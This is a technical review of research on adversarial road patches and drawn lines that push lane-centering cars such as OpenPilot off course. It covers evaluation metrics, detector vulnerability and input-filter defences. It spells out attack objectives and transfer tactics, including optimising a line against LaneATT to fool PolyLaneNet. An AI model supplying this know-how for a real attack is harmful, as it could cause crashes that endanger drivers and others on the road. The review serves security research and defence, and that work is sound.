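Image accuracy can mislead, as an example from the TuSimple images shows. When a patch pushed the car to the right, SCNN scored 63% and PolyLaneNet 51%, although SCNN's lines curved sharply and PolyLaneNet's stayed roughly parallel to the real ones. SCNN also had the highest accuracy under attack on Comma2k19-LD, but PolyLaneNet had the smallest lateral deviation.

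The models were trained on TuSimple images but tested on comma2k19 footage, so the change of dataset might have distorted these results. Sato and Chen checked this in their supplement by fine-tuning all four models on another 100 comma2k19 clips, with OpenPilot's detections as labels. The correlations for normal driving stayed negative and significant, although some were weaker (−0.26 for LaneATT's F1). Under attack, the eight image-score correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.14 and none was significant, including those for UltraFast and PolyLaneNet, which had shown weak agreement before fine-tuning.

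The retraining also suggests that higher accuracy does not harm normal driving. PolyLaneNet's accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 and its average deviation fell from 0.20 to 0.13 metres. LaneATT also improved on both scores. But the average deviation under attack rose for three of the four models and barely changed for LaneATT. A developer who tested only normal driving would have missed this loss of robustness by either score.

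PSLD's correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 under attack probably overstate how well it predicts lateral deviation. To calculate PSLD for an attacked frame, the researchers first replayed the drive up to that frame, with the patch pushing the car off course. The starting point therefore already contained much of the deviation that PSLD was meant to predict. This procedure also requires the slow frame-by-frame simulation that PSLD is supposed to replace. A fairer test would calculate PSLD from images taken at the lane centre, as a training program would have to do.

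The PSLD values are hard to read as distances. Under attack they range from 0.42 to 0.80 metres, and reversing the division by $T_p = 10$ would give a drift of 4 to 8 metres within half a second. The published figures are probably sums over the 20 frames of each clip. They are still useful for ranking models but should not be compared directly with the width of a lane.

PSLD may turn out to be more useful in training than in evaluation. The controller is its only step without usable gradients, and Sato and Chen suggest replacing it with a differentiable one as future work. A developer could then train a detector to reduce the predicted drift directly.

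### What each score leaves out

Image scores are easy to compute, need no assumptions about the car and can be compared with years of published results. *A Comparative Study of Multi-Model Lane Detection Methods* (2025) still relies on them, using CULane's official split and the same evaluation tool for all models to keep the comparison fair and reproducible. E2E-LD, by contrast, needs consecutive frames, the car's position and speed, and an accurate lane centre. Comma2k19-LD supplied these for only 100 seconds of driving.

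Single-image tests put some designs at a disadvantage. OpenPilot's detector carries over information from earlier frames, which might steady the car on a real road, but an image benchmark cannot measure any such benefit. CULane contains no continuous sequences, and none of the four models that Sato and Chen tested has this kind of memory.

An image score also measures only the detector, whereas E2E-LD depends on the detector, the controller and the motion model. Sato and Chen expected the choice of controller to matter little, because any lane-centering system follows the middle of a smooth lane. That is reasonable for normal driving but doubtful under attack. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), an attack pushed the original OpenPilot more than 1.5 metres off course on a straight highway. A planner and controller that accounted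 for the detector's uncertainty cut the deviation by about 66.8%. If a comparison changed the controller along with the detector, an effect of that size would make the detector look much more robust. Studies that compare detectors by E2E-LD should therefore keep everything after the detector fixed.

A car that stops in the middle of its lane can also score well on E2E-LD, because it has no lateral deviation. Some runs in the MetaDrive simulator have produced near-zero scores this way. The replay avoids the problem by using the human driver's speed, but a test in which the system controls its own speed needs a separate measure of progress.

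When a car is meant to respond by stopping, its final position matters too. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a defence that tries to stop a car within its lane after detecting an attack on its position estimate. The paper reports the car's largest deviation before it stops and its deviation once stopped, and treats the final deviation as more important because the car stays there.

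### Later revisions

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024) respond most directly to Sato and Chen in *LSM*. They accept that a result in metres can be more meaningful than a pixel count, but object that E2E-LD ignores the vehicle and its surroundings. A drift of 0.7 metres may be harmless for a narrow car in a wide lane, but it may put a lorry over the line.

The Lane Safety Metric runs from 0 to 1. It compares the midpoint of the detected lines with the true lane centre and allows a deviation of up to half the difference between the lane's width and the vehicle's. The same rule gave the DRP trials their 0.735-metre limit. If the error exceeds 80% of the allowed deviation over a long enough stretch of road, the score depends on how severe a collision could be, given the car's speed and whether the neighbouring lane carries oncoming traffic, cyclists or pedestrians. The model must also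 detect the lines far enough ahead for an emergency stop, with a 10% margin.

In one test case, both detected lines are off target but their midpoint is nearly right, much as in the worked example above. Precision and recall are close to zero, but the safety score is 0.95. In another, the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the detector finds only the first 30 metres of the left line. Precision is about 100% and recall about 75%, but the safety score is zero because the car could not stop within 30 metres.

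The researchers then ran UltraFast and LaneATT in the CARLA simulator and found similar gaps between F1 and safety scores. UltraFast had an F1 of 0.59 on one motorway but an average safety score of 0.93. LaneATT had an F1 of 0.80 on one town route but a safety score of 0.59. Part of the motorway gap comes from the researchers' choice to count a point as wrong if it was more than 10 centimetres off. A typical error of 30 centimetres therefore failed almost everywhere, and a looser limit would have brought the two scores closer.

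The Lane Safety Metric also does not simulate steering. It assumes the car follows the detected centre line, so it cannot show whether the controller would smooth out an error or let it build up over successive frames. These trials did not include road patches, so they did not test whether the metric would rank models correctly under attack.

*EPSM* (2025) revises the lateral part of the metric by averaging the deviation over the whole detected lane, near and far, with the stated aim of a balanced measure. Sato and Chen's supplement suggests a drawback, since average bird's-eye distances correlated only weakly with E2E-LD under attack (0.29 on average), partly because distant points have large errors and little effect on steering. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts only predictions within 25 metres of the car, in order to identify failures in individual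 frames.

Other recent work measures deviation from the lane centre directly, with different limits. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) treats anything over 0.25 metres as an anomaly. The four detectors in Sato and Chen's replays were close to that limit on average even without an attack.

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) fails a car only if it stays more than 0.5 metres from the centre line for two seconds, outside intersections. E2E-LD records the largest deviation at any moment, so the two measures can give different results for the same drive. If a patch pushed a car 0.76 metres off course and the car was back near the centre a second later, it would pass the two-second test, but the DRP trials would count the attack as successful.

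## Which detector architectures are most vulnerable to road patches

PolyLaneNet looks like one of the weakest lane detectors when judged by the number of correct points in images, but like the strongest when it steers a simulated car. Sato and Chen reported this in their 2021 preprint, which attacks SCNN, UltraFast, PolyLaneNet and LaneATT in the same three ways. *WIP*, a 2022 workshop version, repeats the driving results and adds some possible explanations. The comparison uses one model from each of four families, with published weights trained on TuSimple.

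### One objective for four kinds of output

An optimised attack needs a numerical objective to maximise or minimise, and neither existing objective suited all four models. The DRP attack's lane-bending objective works on curves in a bird's-eye view, but these models output lines in the driver's view. *Tricking Lane Detection*, the Tencent study of Tesla's Autopilot, used an objective that applies only to segmentation models. With a different objective for each model, a low success rate might have reflected a poor objective rather than a robust model.

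Sato and Chen instead used the expected road centre, which is the confidence-weighted average of line positions. If a model places the left line at 0.3 of the image width and the right line at 0.7, the expected road centre is 0.5. The attacker raises this value, averaged over all the attacked frames, to steer the car right and lowers it to steer left.

SCNN and UltraFast output a probability map for each line, so for them the objective is

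$$\frac{1}{L H}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{W} i\,P^{l}_{ij},$$

where $L$ is the number of maps, $W$ and $H$ are their width and height, and $P^{l}_{ij}$ is the probability that line $l$ passes through column $i$ of row $j$. PolyLaneNet outputs a polynomial $p_l$ for each line, and the objective averages their values over a set of image heights $\mathcal{H}$:

$$\frac{1}{L\,|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{H}} p_l(j).$$

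For LaneATT it is a sum over the set of anchors $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\sum_{l\in\mathcal{A}} \pi^{l}\left[\frac{1}{|\Delta^{l}|}\sum_{j\in\Delta^{l}}\big(a^{l}_{j}+\delta^{l}_{j}\big)\right],$$

where $\pi^l$ is the model's confidence in anchor $l$, $a^l_j$ is the anchor's position at height $j$, $\delta^l_j$ is the predicted offset, and $\Delta^l$ is the set of heights that the anchor covers.

Attacks that share an objective may not be equally strong. As printed, the formulas for SCNN and LaneATT do not divide by the total confidence, so an attack to the left can lower the objective just by reducing the model's confidence in its lines. PolyLaneNet's formula contains no confidence term, so the optimiser has to move the lines. The objective also counts every detected line, although only the two beside the car affect the steering.

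### Three attacks

The white-box patch has the same limits on appearance as the DRP attack but optimises the expected road centre over 200 iterations. The black-box patch also has these limits and uses 100 randomly altered versions per iteration, 20,000 in all, to estimate the gradient.

The drawn-line search covers the same patch area and widths from 1.2 to 12 centimetres. It uses a tree-structured Parzen estimator, which selects promising lines to try next based on earlier results, and also runs for 200 iterations.

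### Results on still images

For the image test, Sato and Chen picked 30 random clips from TuSimple and attacked each one twice, once to the left and once to the right. The patch area was 3.6 metres wide and 36 metres long. They scored only the two lines beside the car, so their accuracies without an attack differ from the published ones.

| Image accuracy | No attack | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Drawn line |
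|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 51% | 87% | 78% |
| SCNN | 89% | 58% | 86% | 72% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 36% | 83% | 58% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 53% | 65% | 68% |

LaneATT has the highest accuracy in every column except the white-box one, where SCNN leads. Either UltraFast or PolyLaneNet scores lowest in each column, and Sato and Chen call these two the least robust by image scores.

Without an attack, PolyLaneNet is 15 to 22 points less accurate than the other models, but attacks reduce its accuracy the least. A white-box patch lowers it by 19 points, compared with 31 for SCNN, 43 for LaneATT and 51 for UltraFast. A drawn line lowers it by 4 points, compared with 16 to 29 for the others. F1 scores follow the same pattern, with white-box patches cutting PolyLaneNet's from 50% to 19% and UltraFast's from 77% to 8%. Some of this difference may arise because a patch can't spoil a point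 that PolyLaneNet already got wrong. Even so, the image results suggest that attacks move PolyLaneNet's lines less than those of the other models.

### Results when the detector steers

The driving test replays 20 highway clips from comma2k19, again with one attack in each direction, and uses a patch 5.4 metres wide. An attack succeeds if the car goes 0.735 metres off course within 2.5 seconds, the highway limit from the DRP trials. Targeted success counts only deviations in the attacker's intended direction, while untargeted success counts deviations in either direction. The benign failure rate is the share of clips in which the car strays that far from the human driver's path without any attack.

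| | Benign failure | White-box patch, targeted | Black-box patch, targeted | Drawn line, targeted | White-box patch, untargeted | Black-box patch, untargeted | Drawn line, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 20% | 78% | 53% | 90% | 98% | 88% | 95% |
| SCNN | 30% | 78% | 43% | 58% | 98% | 75% | 70% |
| UltraFast | 25% | 75% | 50% | 83% | 90% | 48% (disputed) | 93% |
| PolyLaneNet | 5% | 48% | 25% | 30% | 78% | 43% | 48% |

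UltraFast's untargeted success rate of 48% under black-box patches cannot be right if the targeted rate is 50%, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. The preprint's transfer results give 93% for the same test, but Sato and Chen changed that figure to 48% in the workshop version.

The image ranking largely reverses for road patches. LaneATT, the most accurate model without an attack, is the most vulnerable or tied for most vulnerable in nearly every column. PolyLaneNet has the lowest attack success rate in every column.

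The size of the reversal depends on the attack. Each of the 40 scenarios is worth 2.5 percentage points. White-box patches achieved their targeted goal 31 times against both LaneATT and SCNN, 30 times against UltraFast and 19 times against PolyLaneNet, so the first three models are effectively tied. The models differed much more clearly under drawn lines, which succeeded 36 times against LaneATT, 33 against UltraFast, 23 against SCNN and 12 against PolyLaneNet.

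Against LaneATT and UltraFast, a single drawn line worked better than a patch made with full knowledge of the model. Sato and Chen suggest that gradient methods can settle on a mediocre pattern that a broader search would avoid. Unlike the line, the patch also had to look like dirt, so it's unclear how much the search method mattered.

Black-box patches often sent the car the wrong way. With LaneATT, the car left its path in 88% of scenarios but went in the intended direction in only 53%. Doubling the iterations against PolyLaneNet raised the share of scenarios in which the car went the intended way only from 25% to 27.5%, a gain of one scenario. Sato and Chen suspect that the limits on the patch's appearance are too complex for estimated gradients to handle.

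The two tests also used different footage and patch widths, which may account for some of the reversal. The 2022 follow-up by Sato and Chen removes that problem by computing both scores on the same footage:

| White-box patch, same clips | Image accuracy | Average lateral deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 60% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 59% | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 51% | 0.72 m |

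LaneATT ranks last on both the image and driving scores, and SCNN beats UltraFast on both. Only PolyLaneNet changes position relative to the other models, so it accounts for most of the disagreement between the two scores.

### PolyLaneNet and borrowed attacks

PolyLaneNet's low attack success rates could mean that few patterns fool it, or that the search failed to find them. Sato and Chen tested whether attacks transfer between models by trying each attack on all four. Lines optimised against PolyLaneNet pushed the car using it off course in 48% of scenarios, while lines optimised against LaneATT pushed that same car off course in 90%.

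The table below gives two untargeted attack success rates against each of the four models: the rate for attacks made for that model, and the highest rate for attacks made for any of the four.

| Model under attack | Own white-box patch | Best white-box patch | Own drawn line | Best drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 98% | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| SCNN | 98% | 98% | 70% | 83% |
| UltraFast | 90% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
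| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 88% | 48% | 90% |

PolyLaneNet's advantage shrinks by about half under white-box patches and disappears under drawn lines. An attacker could exploit this weakness to drawn lines without access to PolyLaneNet by optimising a line against LaneATT, whose code is public. Sato and Chen interpret the result as a sign that PolyLaneNet is vulnerable but makes attacks harder to generate. That is much weaker protection than resistance to the attacks themselves. Only black-box patches remain ineffective, moving a car using PolyLaneNet off course in 38 to 43% of scenarios, whichever model the patches came from.

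These transfer rates count departures in either direction, and Sato and Chen give no rates for targeted attacks. They also report no control with an unpatterned patch. Patches designed for PolyLaneNet worked on LaneATT in 95% of scenarios, almost as often as patches designed for LaneATT, so LaneATT may be vulnerable to a wide range of patterns.

### Explanations for the differences

PolyLaneNet draws each lane line as a single cubic, so a patch can't bend one part of the line without changing the rest. That might make the model more stable. Sato and Chen emphasise another possibility, that the model's bias towards straight lines helps it on highways, which are mostly straight. A model that drew straight lines regardless of the image would look robust on highway footage but fail on a bend. They did not test bends separately.

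OpenPilot is another reason to doubt that curve fitting protects a detector. Its model also fits curves, yet DRP patches succeeded against it in nearly all of the original trials. Those trials used a different objective and included local roads, so their success rates are not directly comparable with PolyLaneNet's 48%. But results vary so much among curve-fitting models that a developer can infer little from them about another one.

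Sato and Chen suggest that drawn lines work so well against LaneATT because a painted straight line may closely match one of its straight anchors. Alternatively, they suggest that LaneATT overfit to TuSimple, where the images are brighter and have more contrast than those in comma2k19.

The follow-up study's fine-tuning on comma2k19 footage partly tests the second explanation. LaneATT still ranked last afterwards, with an average deviation under white-box patches of 0.71 metres instead of 0.72, so a mismatch between datasets seems unlikely to explain its weakness to patches. Sato and Chen did not repeat the drawn-line attack after fine-tuning, so neither explanation for the weakness to drawn lines has direct support.

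Fine-tuning affected PolyLaneNet more than SCNN. PolyLaneNet's deviation under attack rose from 0.38 to 0.54 metres, while SCNN's rose from 0.48 to 0.52. In their supplement, Sato and Chen still describe PolyLaneNet as the most robust model, but SCNN deviated slightly less after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did not change PolyLaneNet's architecture, so architecture alone cannot explain its original lead.

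UltraFast and SCNN both assign probabilities to positions in the image, yet attacks using drawn lines worked much better on UltraFast. In the workshop version, Sato and Chen propose that UltraFast relies too heavily on local features because it makes a separate choice for each row. They suggest that SCNN may use more of the wider scene, including how lane lines run roughly parallel. SCNN passes information between rows and columns, which could supply that context.

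This account has two problems. UltraFast is designed to use features from the whole image for each choice. In the follow-up study, Sato and Chen also describe SCNN as less dependent on global information than the other models, because it tends to detect the same spot consistently from frame to frame. Neither study settles the question, because neither tested attacks on SCNN without message passing or UltraFast with it.

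In the workshop version, Sato and Chen also observe that Tesla's Model S used segmentation and OpenPilot used curve fitting, the two approaches that resisted drawn lines best. They attribute these choices to careful design by the companies. They offer no evidence of the companies' reasons, and elsewhere they give low computing requirements as the main advantage of OpenPilot's approach.

### Other differences between the models

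Sato and Chen tested only one set of weights for each family. Retraining LaneATT from a different random starting point might change its attack success rate by several points, but they did not measure this variation. They chose SCNN because it had won the TuSimple competition, and the other three because they had the highest accuracy among models with official code. LaneATT was the only anchor-based model with public code, so they caution that its weakness may not extend to other anchor-based models.

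The models also differ in their backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. UltraFast used ResNet-18, LaneATT the deeper ResNet-34, and PolyLaneNet the compact EfficientNet-b0. A difference in vulnerability could therefore come from the backbone rather than from how the model represents a lane line. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), which studies detectors corrupted through their training data, avoids this problem by using a ResNet-34 backbone for all its models. A patch study could easily do the same.

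Even without an attack, PolyLaneNet failed in one of the 20 highway clips, while the others failed in four to six. A car that already drifts may need only a small extra deviation to leave its lane, and measuring from its unattacked path does not fully correct for that. PolyLaneNet's performance is described in the workshop version as a typical trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but the trade-off appears only if accuracy means image accuracy. In the driving test, PolyLaneNet did best both with and without an attack.

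### Three generations of OpenPilot

Sato and colleagues tested a narrower range of designs in the original DRP study. They wanted to attack detectors from several manufacturers, but OpenPilot was the only production system with open code, so they used three of its versions. All three combine a convolutional network with a recurrent part that uses information from earlier frames.

Version 0.5.9 is the smallest, with 1.6 million parameters, 49 layers and a simple recurrent layer. Version 0.6.6 has 4.2 million parameters and 124 layers. It uses a gated recurrent unit, which learns what to keep from earlier frames, and batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. Version 0.7.0 is slightly smaller and does not use batch normalisation.

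On the same 80 scenarios, patches designed for each version succeeded 100% of the time against versions 0.5.9 and 0.7.0 and 90% of the time against 0.6.6, with average success times between 0.887 and 0.940 seconds. The more advanced memory in version 0.7.0 gave no visible protection over the simple one in 0.5.9. Sato and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation made version 0.6.6 harder to attack, although other research had found that it weakens robustness. They didn't test this by removing batch normalisation, and 0.6.6 is also the largest of the three models.

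Patches designed for one software version worked on the others 63% of the time on average. An update might therefore defeat some patches already on the road, but an attacker could download the new version and make another patch.

### Newer designs

No road-patch results appear to have been published for CLRNet and its successors, transformer-based lane detectors, or detectors that output lines in 3D or in a bird's-eye view. *Securing the Lane* (2025) tests patches in a driving simulator, but on SCNN and three other established networks. *Safety2Drive* (2025) attacks CLRNet only with digital changes to the camera image and uses physical patches only against object detectors.

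*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* reports the closest result for recent lane detectors. CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet all mistook bright strips inside a shadow for lane lines, and some strip shapes fooled all three. The strips are plain shapes, more like a drawn line than a DRP pattern, so the result shows that newer models can still detect false lines, but not how those models would handle an optimised patch.

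The closest evidence on bird's-eye-view models comes from object detection. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) attacks the BEVDet detector with posters on the road surface, which worked best at distances of 9 to 10 metres on one dataset. Converting the image to a bird's-eye view evidently does not stop such posters from misleading a network, though detecting cars is a different task from detecting lane lines. CLRNet may be more urgent to test than bird's-eye-view models because it also starts from straight-line anchors, which Sato and Chen suspected of making LaneATT vulnerable.

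## Filtering the camera image before detection

No detector architecture has proved reliably hard to attack, so a developer may try filtering the camera image instead. Sato and colleagues tried five input transformations against the DRP attack: JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, Gaussian noise, median blurring and autoencoder reconstruction. They took all five from research on other vision tasks and knew of no earlier test on a lane detector.

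### What each filter does to a pattern and to a lane line

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. It then rounds the strength of each wave, which removes faint detail. Many attacks change the fine detail of an image because human eyes are less sensitive to it. According to *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (2022), compression could therefore counteract these attacks.

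The edge of a lane line is also fine detail, but it survives moderate compression because the paint is much brighter than the asphalt. At quality 1, the lowest setting in the trial, the rounding is so coarse that a block's average brightness can take only about nine values. On plain asphalt, a line one pixel wide and 60 grey levels brighter than the road (out of 256) would vanish. A stain only 51 levels brighter would survive if it covered a whole block, because it would shift the block's average. The largest brightness changes in the DRP patches were about that size.

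Bit-depth reduction leaves fewer brightness levels in each colour channel. For a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 and a depth of $b$ bits, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), which tests similar filters on object detection, gives the formula

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\operatorname{round}\big(x\,(2^b-1)\big)}{2^b-1}.$$

Reducing an ordinary image's bit depth cuts the number of levels per channel from 256 to 8 at 3 bits, or to 4 at 2 bits. Changes much smaller than the gap between levels usually disappear. At 3 bits the gap is 0.14 on a 0-to-1 scale, so a DRP pattern's largest changes, about 0.20, still move a pixel by at least one level. At 2 bits the gap is 0.33, and the same change may disappear or grow.

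In principle this filter favours the lane line, because the DRP rules keep the pattern darker than the paint. This advantage is smaller when the line is worn. Coarse levels also turn gentle changes in the asphalt's brightness into bands with hard edges, which a detector could mistake for lines.

Gaussian noise adds a small random number to each pixel to try to mask an attacker's carefully chosen changes. The strongest noise in the trial had a standard deviation of 5% of the brightness range, but noise averages out over an area. Across 100 pixels, the average shifts by only about 0.5%, whereas a typical DRP pattern changed the road's brightness by 3.3% on average. A network that combines information from many pixels can therefore still detect the pattern. It can also still detect most lane lines, which are thin but long, although a faint line far ahead covers few pixels and is easier to lose.

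Median blurring replaces each pixel with the middle value in a square window around it. This removes isolated specks and keeps the edges of large shapes fairly sharp. It also removes a roughly vertical lane line wherever the line fills less than half the window. A 5-by-5-pixel window therefore removes lines up to two pixels wide, and a 20-by-20 window removes lines narrower than ten pixels.

OpenPilot's detector receives an image only 512 pixels wide. A painted line 12 centimetres across would be ten pixels wide only close to the car, where the 3.6-metre lane fills 300 pixels. Beyond that point, the largest filter window would erase the line. A DRP patch 5.4 metres wide would cover 450 pixels at the same distance, so broad light and dark areas within it could remain.

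An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Developers train it on clean images so that it learns to reproduce ordinary scenes. It should then fail to reproduce an attack pattern, which was not in those images. However, stains on asphalt are common in driving footage, so an autoencoder may reproduce a dirt-like pattern quite accurately. It may reproduce the lane lines less accurately, because they cover so little of the image that blurring them barely raises the average error that training usually minimises.

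### The five-filter trial

Sato and colleagues applied each filter to the 80 replay scenarios from the main DRP trials and used the same criteria for a successful attack. Without a filter, patches at their default visibility setting had succeeded in all 80. They also replayed the scenarios with the filter but no patch to measure how often the car stayed in its lane, which they call the benign-case success rate.

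| Filter | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | quality 50 | quality 1 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 7 bits | 2 bits |
| Gaussian noise (standard deviation on a scale from −1 to 1) | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Median blurring | 5 × 5 pixels | 20 × 20 pixels |
| Autoencoder | design with the least compression | design with the most compression |

Two of the four autoencoders were existing designs for tiny images, and the other two were versions that Sato and colleagues adapted to the detector's larger input. They trained all four on comma2k19 footage but left out the 80 test scenarios because an autoencoder might otherwise have memorised those roads.

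Some of these settings are more severe than those in earlier work. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), which helped popularise such filters for image classifiers, used JPEG at quality 75 and a bit depth of 3. Every JPEG setting in the DRP trial used stronger compression than quality 75.

Each of the five filters reduced attack success at some settings, but those settings also made the car leave its lane in some drives without a patch. At settings where the car stayed in its lane in every drive without a patch, the attack succeeded in 99 to 100% of the 80 scenarios, so the filter stopped at most one attack.

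Filtering may have impaired driving without a patch more than this result suggests. The benign test counted only departures from the lane, so a filter that made the car weave within its lane would still have scored 100%. Each clip was also used for two attacks, so the drives without a patch covered only 40 different stretches of road.

### Why the patches survived

Sato and colleagues suggest that the filters failed because they were meant for faint, digital changes. A more specific reason is that the patch optimisation included blur, so a pattern that relied on very fine detail would have scored worse than a coarser one. A mild filter therefore removes detail that the attack does not need.

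Stronger compression or median blurring erases the narrow lane lines before the broader shapes in the pattern. A fall in attack success at a strong setting therefore does not prove that the filter removed the pattern. The detector may have stopped responding to the road surface, including the real lane lines, leaving few detected lines for the attack to distort.

The trial also favoured the filters, because Sato and colleagues had optimised the patches against the unfiltered detector. An adaptive attacker would optimise them through the filter. Doing so would gain almost nothing at the mild settings, where nearly every old patch already worked, but might recover part of the lost success rate at the strong settings. The reductions in the trial are therefore closer to a best case for the defender than to the protection a car would have against an attacker who knew about the filter.

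### When would a costly filter be worth using?

A developer might accept some benign failures if a filter stopped enough attacks. The following figures are invented to show how the trade-off works. Suppose a filter cuts attack success from 97.5% to 50% but makes the car leave its lane in 2% of scenarios without a patch. If patches appear in a share $p$ of all scenarios, the filter reduces total failures only when

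$$0.975\,p > 0.50\,p + 0.02\,(1-p),$$

which gives $p > 0.02/0.495$, or just over 4%. Patches would have to appear in about one scenario in 25.

At a lower rate, the filter causes far more failures than it prevents. If 100 out of a million scenarios contain a patch, the filter prevents about 48 failures and causes about 20,000. The break-even point also rises if the attacker adapts. If re-optimised patches succeeded 90% of the time despite the filter, patches would have to appear in about 21% of scenarios for the filter to break even.

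A test as small as the DRP trial could easily miss a 2% benign failure rate. If failures were independent, such a filter would have about a 45% chance of passing all 40 clips. The developer would then record a benign success rate of 100% and might put the filter into every car.

Base rates are a weak guide when an attacker chooses where to put the patches. They can pick a busy road, where hundreds of cars meet the same patch, or a bend beside oncoming traffic, where a failure is most likely to kill. The rate can also jump from almost zero once someone publishes a working pattern. The calculation also treats every failure as equally bad. A driver may have time to correct a slow drift caused by a filter, but the DRP attacks took less than a second on average.

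### The same filters on newer lane detectors

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* tests four of the five filters on TwinLiteNet, HybridNets and CLRerNet. The researchers applied a filter to frames in which the strips of light had produced a false lane line, then checked whether that line disappeared.

Gaussian noise and median blurring stopped almost no attacks at any setting. Reducing the image's bit depth to 4 or 5 stopped 10 to 12% of attacks on TwinLiteNet and HybridNets, and up to about 18% on CLRerNet. JPEG compression at quality 1 stopped the most, roughly 39 to 45%, but at quality 30 and above it typically stopped less than a quarter. The researchers didn't measure how the filters affected ordinary lane-keeping, though they expected compression as heavy as quality 1 to harm it.

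A bright strip is even harder to filter out than a dirt pattern. It has about the same width, brightness and sharp edges as real paint, so a filter that uses only local brightness and detail cannot tell them apart. Tracking the lane over time worked better. A Kalman filter, which predicts each line's position from its earlier positions, rejected the detectors' false lines in 58.5 to 68.0% of cases. It might help less against a DRP patch, which can bend the detected lane gradually instead of adding a new line.

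Against other patches, *Securing the Lane* reports that Gaussian noise reduced attack success without costing accuracy in a driving simulator, while Gaussian blur disappointed.

### Diffusion models and learned denoisers

Newer filters use diffusion models, which are trained to turn random noise into realistic images. The software adds some noise to a camera frame, and the model then removes it, ideally along with the attack pattern. Nobody appears to have published a test of this method on a lane detector attacked with a road patch, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

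The closest test of such filtering used MapTR, a model that draws road boundaries and lane dividers on a map from several cameras. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared JPEG compression, median blurring and the diffusion filter DiffPure against three attacks meant to hide boundaries. One attack changed individual pixels, one placed patches at the roadside, and one searched for realistic changes to the scene, such as shadows or wet road. On clean images, MapTR found an average of 8.14 boundaries per scene.

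| Boundaries found per scene | No filter | JPEG, quality 75 | Median, 3 × 3 | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| Roadside patch | 6.58 | 7.61 | 7.93 | 7.89 |
| Realistic scene changes | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |

The filters restored 66 to 87% of the boundaries hidden by the roadside patches, so filtering can work against physical patches. But those patches looked like blocks of multicoloured noise, full of the fine detail that filters remove. The filters restored only 19 to 36% of the boundaries hidden by the realistic scene changes. A DRP pattern is grey, blurred and designed to look like dirt, so it is closer to a shadow than to coloured noise.

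DiffPure did better when the realistic changes added false boundaries instead of hiding real ones. It removed about three-quarters of the extra detections, while JPEG removed hardly any. But these scores only count boundaries and don't measure whether the restored ones were in the right place, and a car needs the exact position of each line.

Position errors are clearer in work on OpenPilot's Supercombo model, which detects both lane lines and the car ahead. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the model's estimate of the distance to the car ahead and then filtered the images. They compared two familiar filters with randomisation, which resizes, pads or adds noise to each image at random, and a diffusion method called DiffPIR. The table gives the average change in estimated distance. The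 last column uses plain random noise, which hardly affected the unfiltered model, so it roughly measures how much filtering changes the estimate when there is no attack.

| Average distance error, in metres | Strong attack, car within 20 m | Strong attack, car at 60–80 m | Random noise, car at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.45 | 8.49 | 0.14 |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 2.20 | −1.89 |
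| Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 | 0.94 | −2.57 |
| Randomisation | 5.04 | −21.25 | −24.18 |
| DiffPIR | 4.98 | −3.77 | −5.27 |

Randomisation and DiffPIR removed most of the error at close range, while median blurring and bit-depth reduction removed little of it. But randomisation and DiffPIR also made distant cars seem nearer than they were, even when there was no real attack. Randomisation would probably work badly for a lane detector, because resizing or padding an image moves the lines within it. DiffPIR's smaller errors could matter too, since a lane detector uses the distant part of the road to judge how the road curves.

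DiffPIR is too slow to use in its present form. Chen and colleagues measured 1 to 2 seconds per image, whereas OpenPilot processes a frame every 50 milliseconds. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a car travels 29 to 58 metres in the time DiffPIR takes to clean one image, which is about the length of a DRP patch or more. The simple filters took about 20 milliseconds per frame, which is still two-fifths of the time available.

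Learned denoisers can avoid the many repeated steps of a diffusion model, but early results are modest. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) tests an autoencoder on a vehicle detector attacked with Perlin noise, a smooth, cloudy texture somewhat closer to road dirt than pixel noise. The attack cut average precision by 43.3%, and the autoencoder recovered 3.7%. The improvement was 10.8% on a more lenient version of the score.

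Another approach is to find the patch first and repair only that part of the image, so that clean frames pass through unchanged. *DiffPAD* (2024) does this because ordinary diffusion cleaning targets small changes spread over the whole image and may be inadequate against a concentrated patch. Some related methods look for areas with unusually complex texture. A low-contrast dirt pattern is harder for them to detect, and real road repairs could set off false alarms. Even when the patch is found, repairing the image is difficult because a DRP patch can be wider than the lane and has the real lane lines drawn across it. The software would have to replace up to 36 metres of road without moving those lines.

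## Adversarial training of lane detectors

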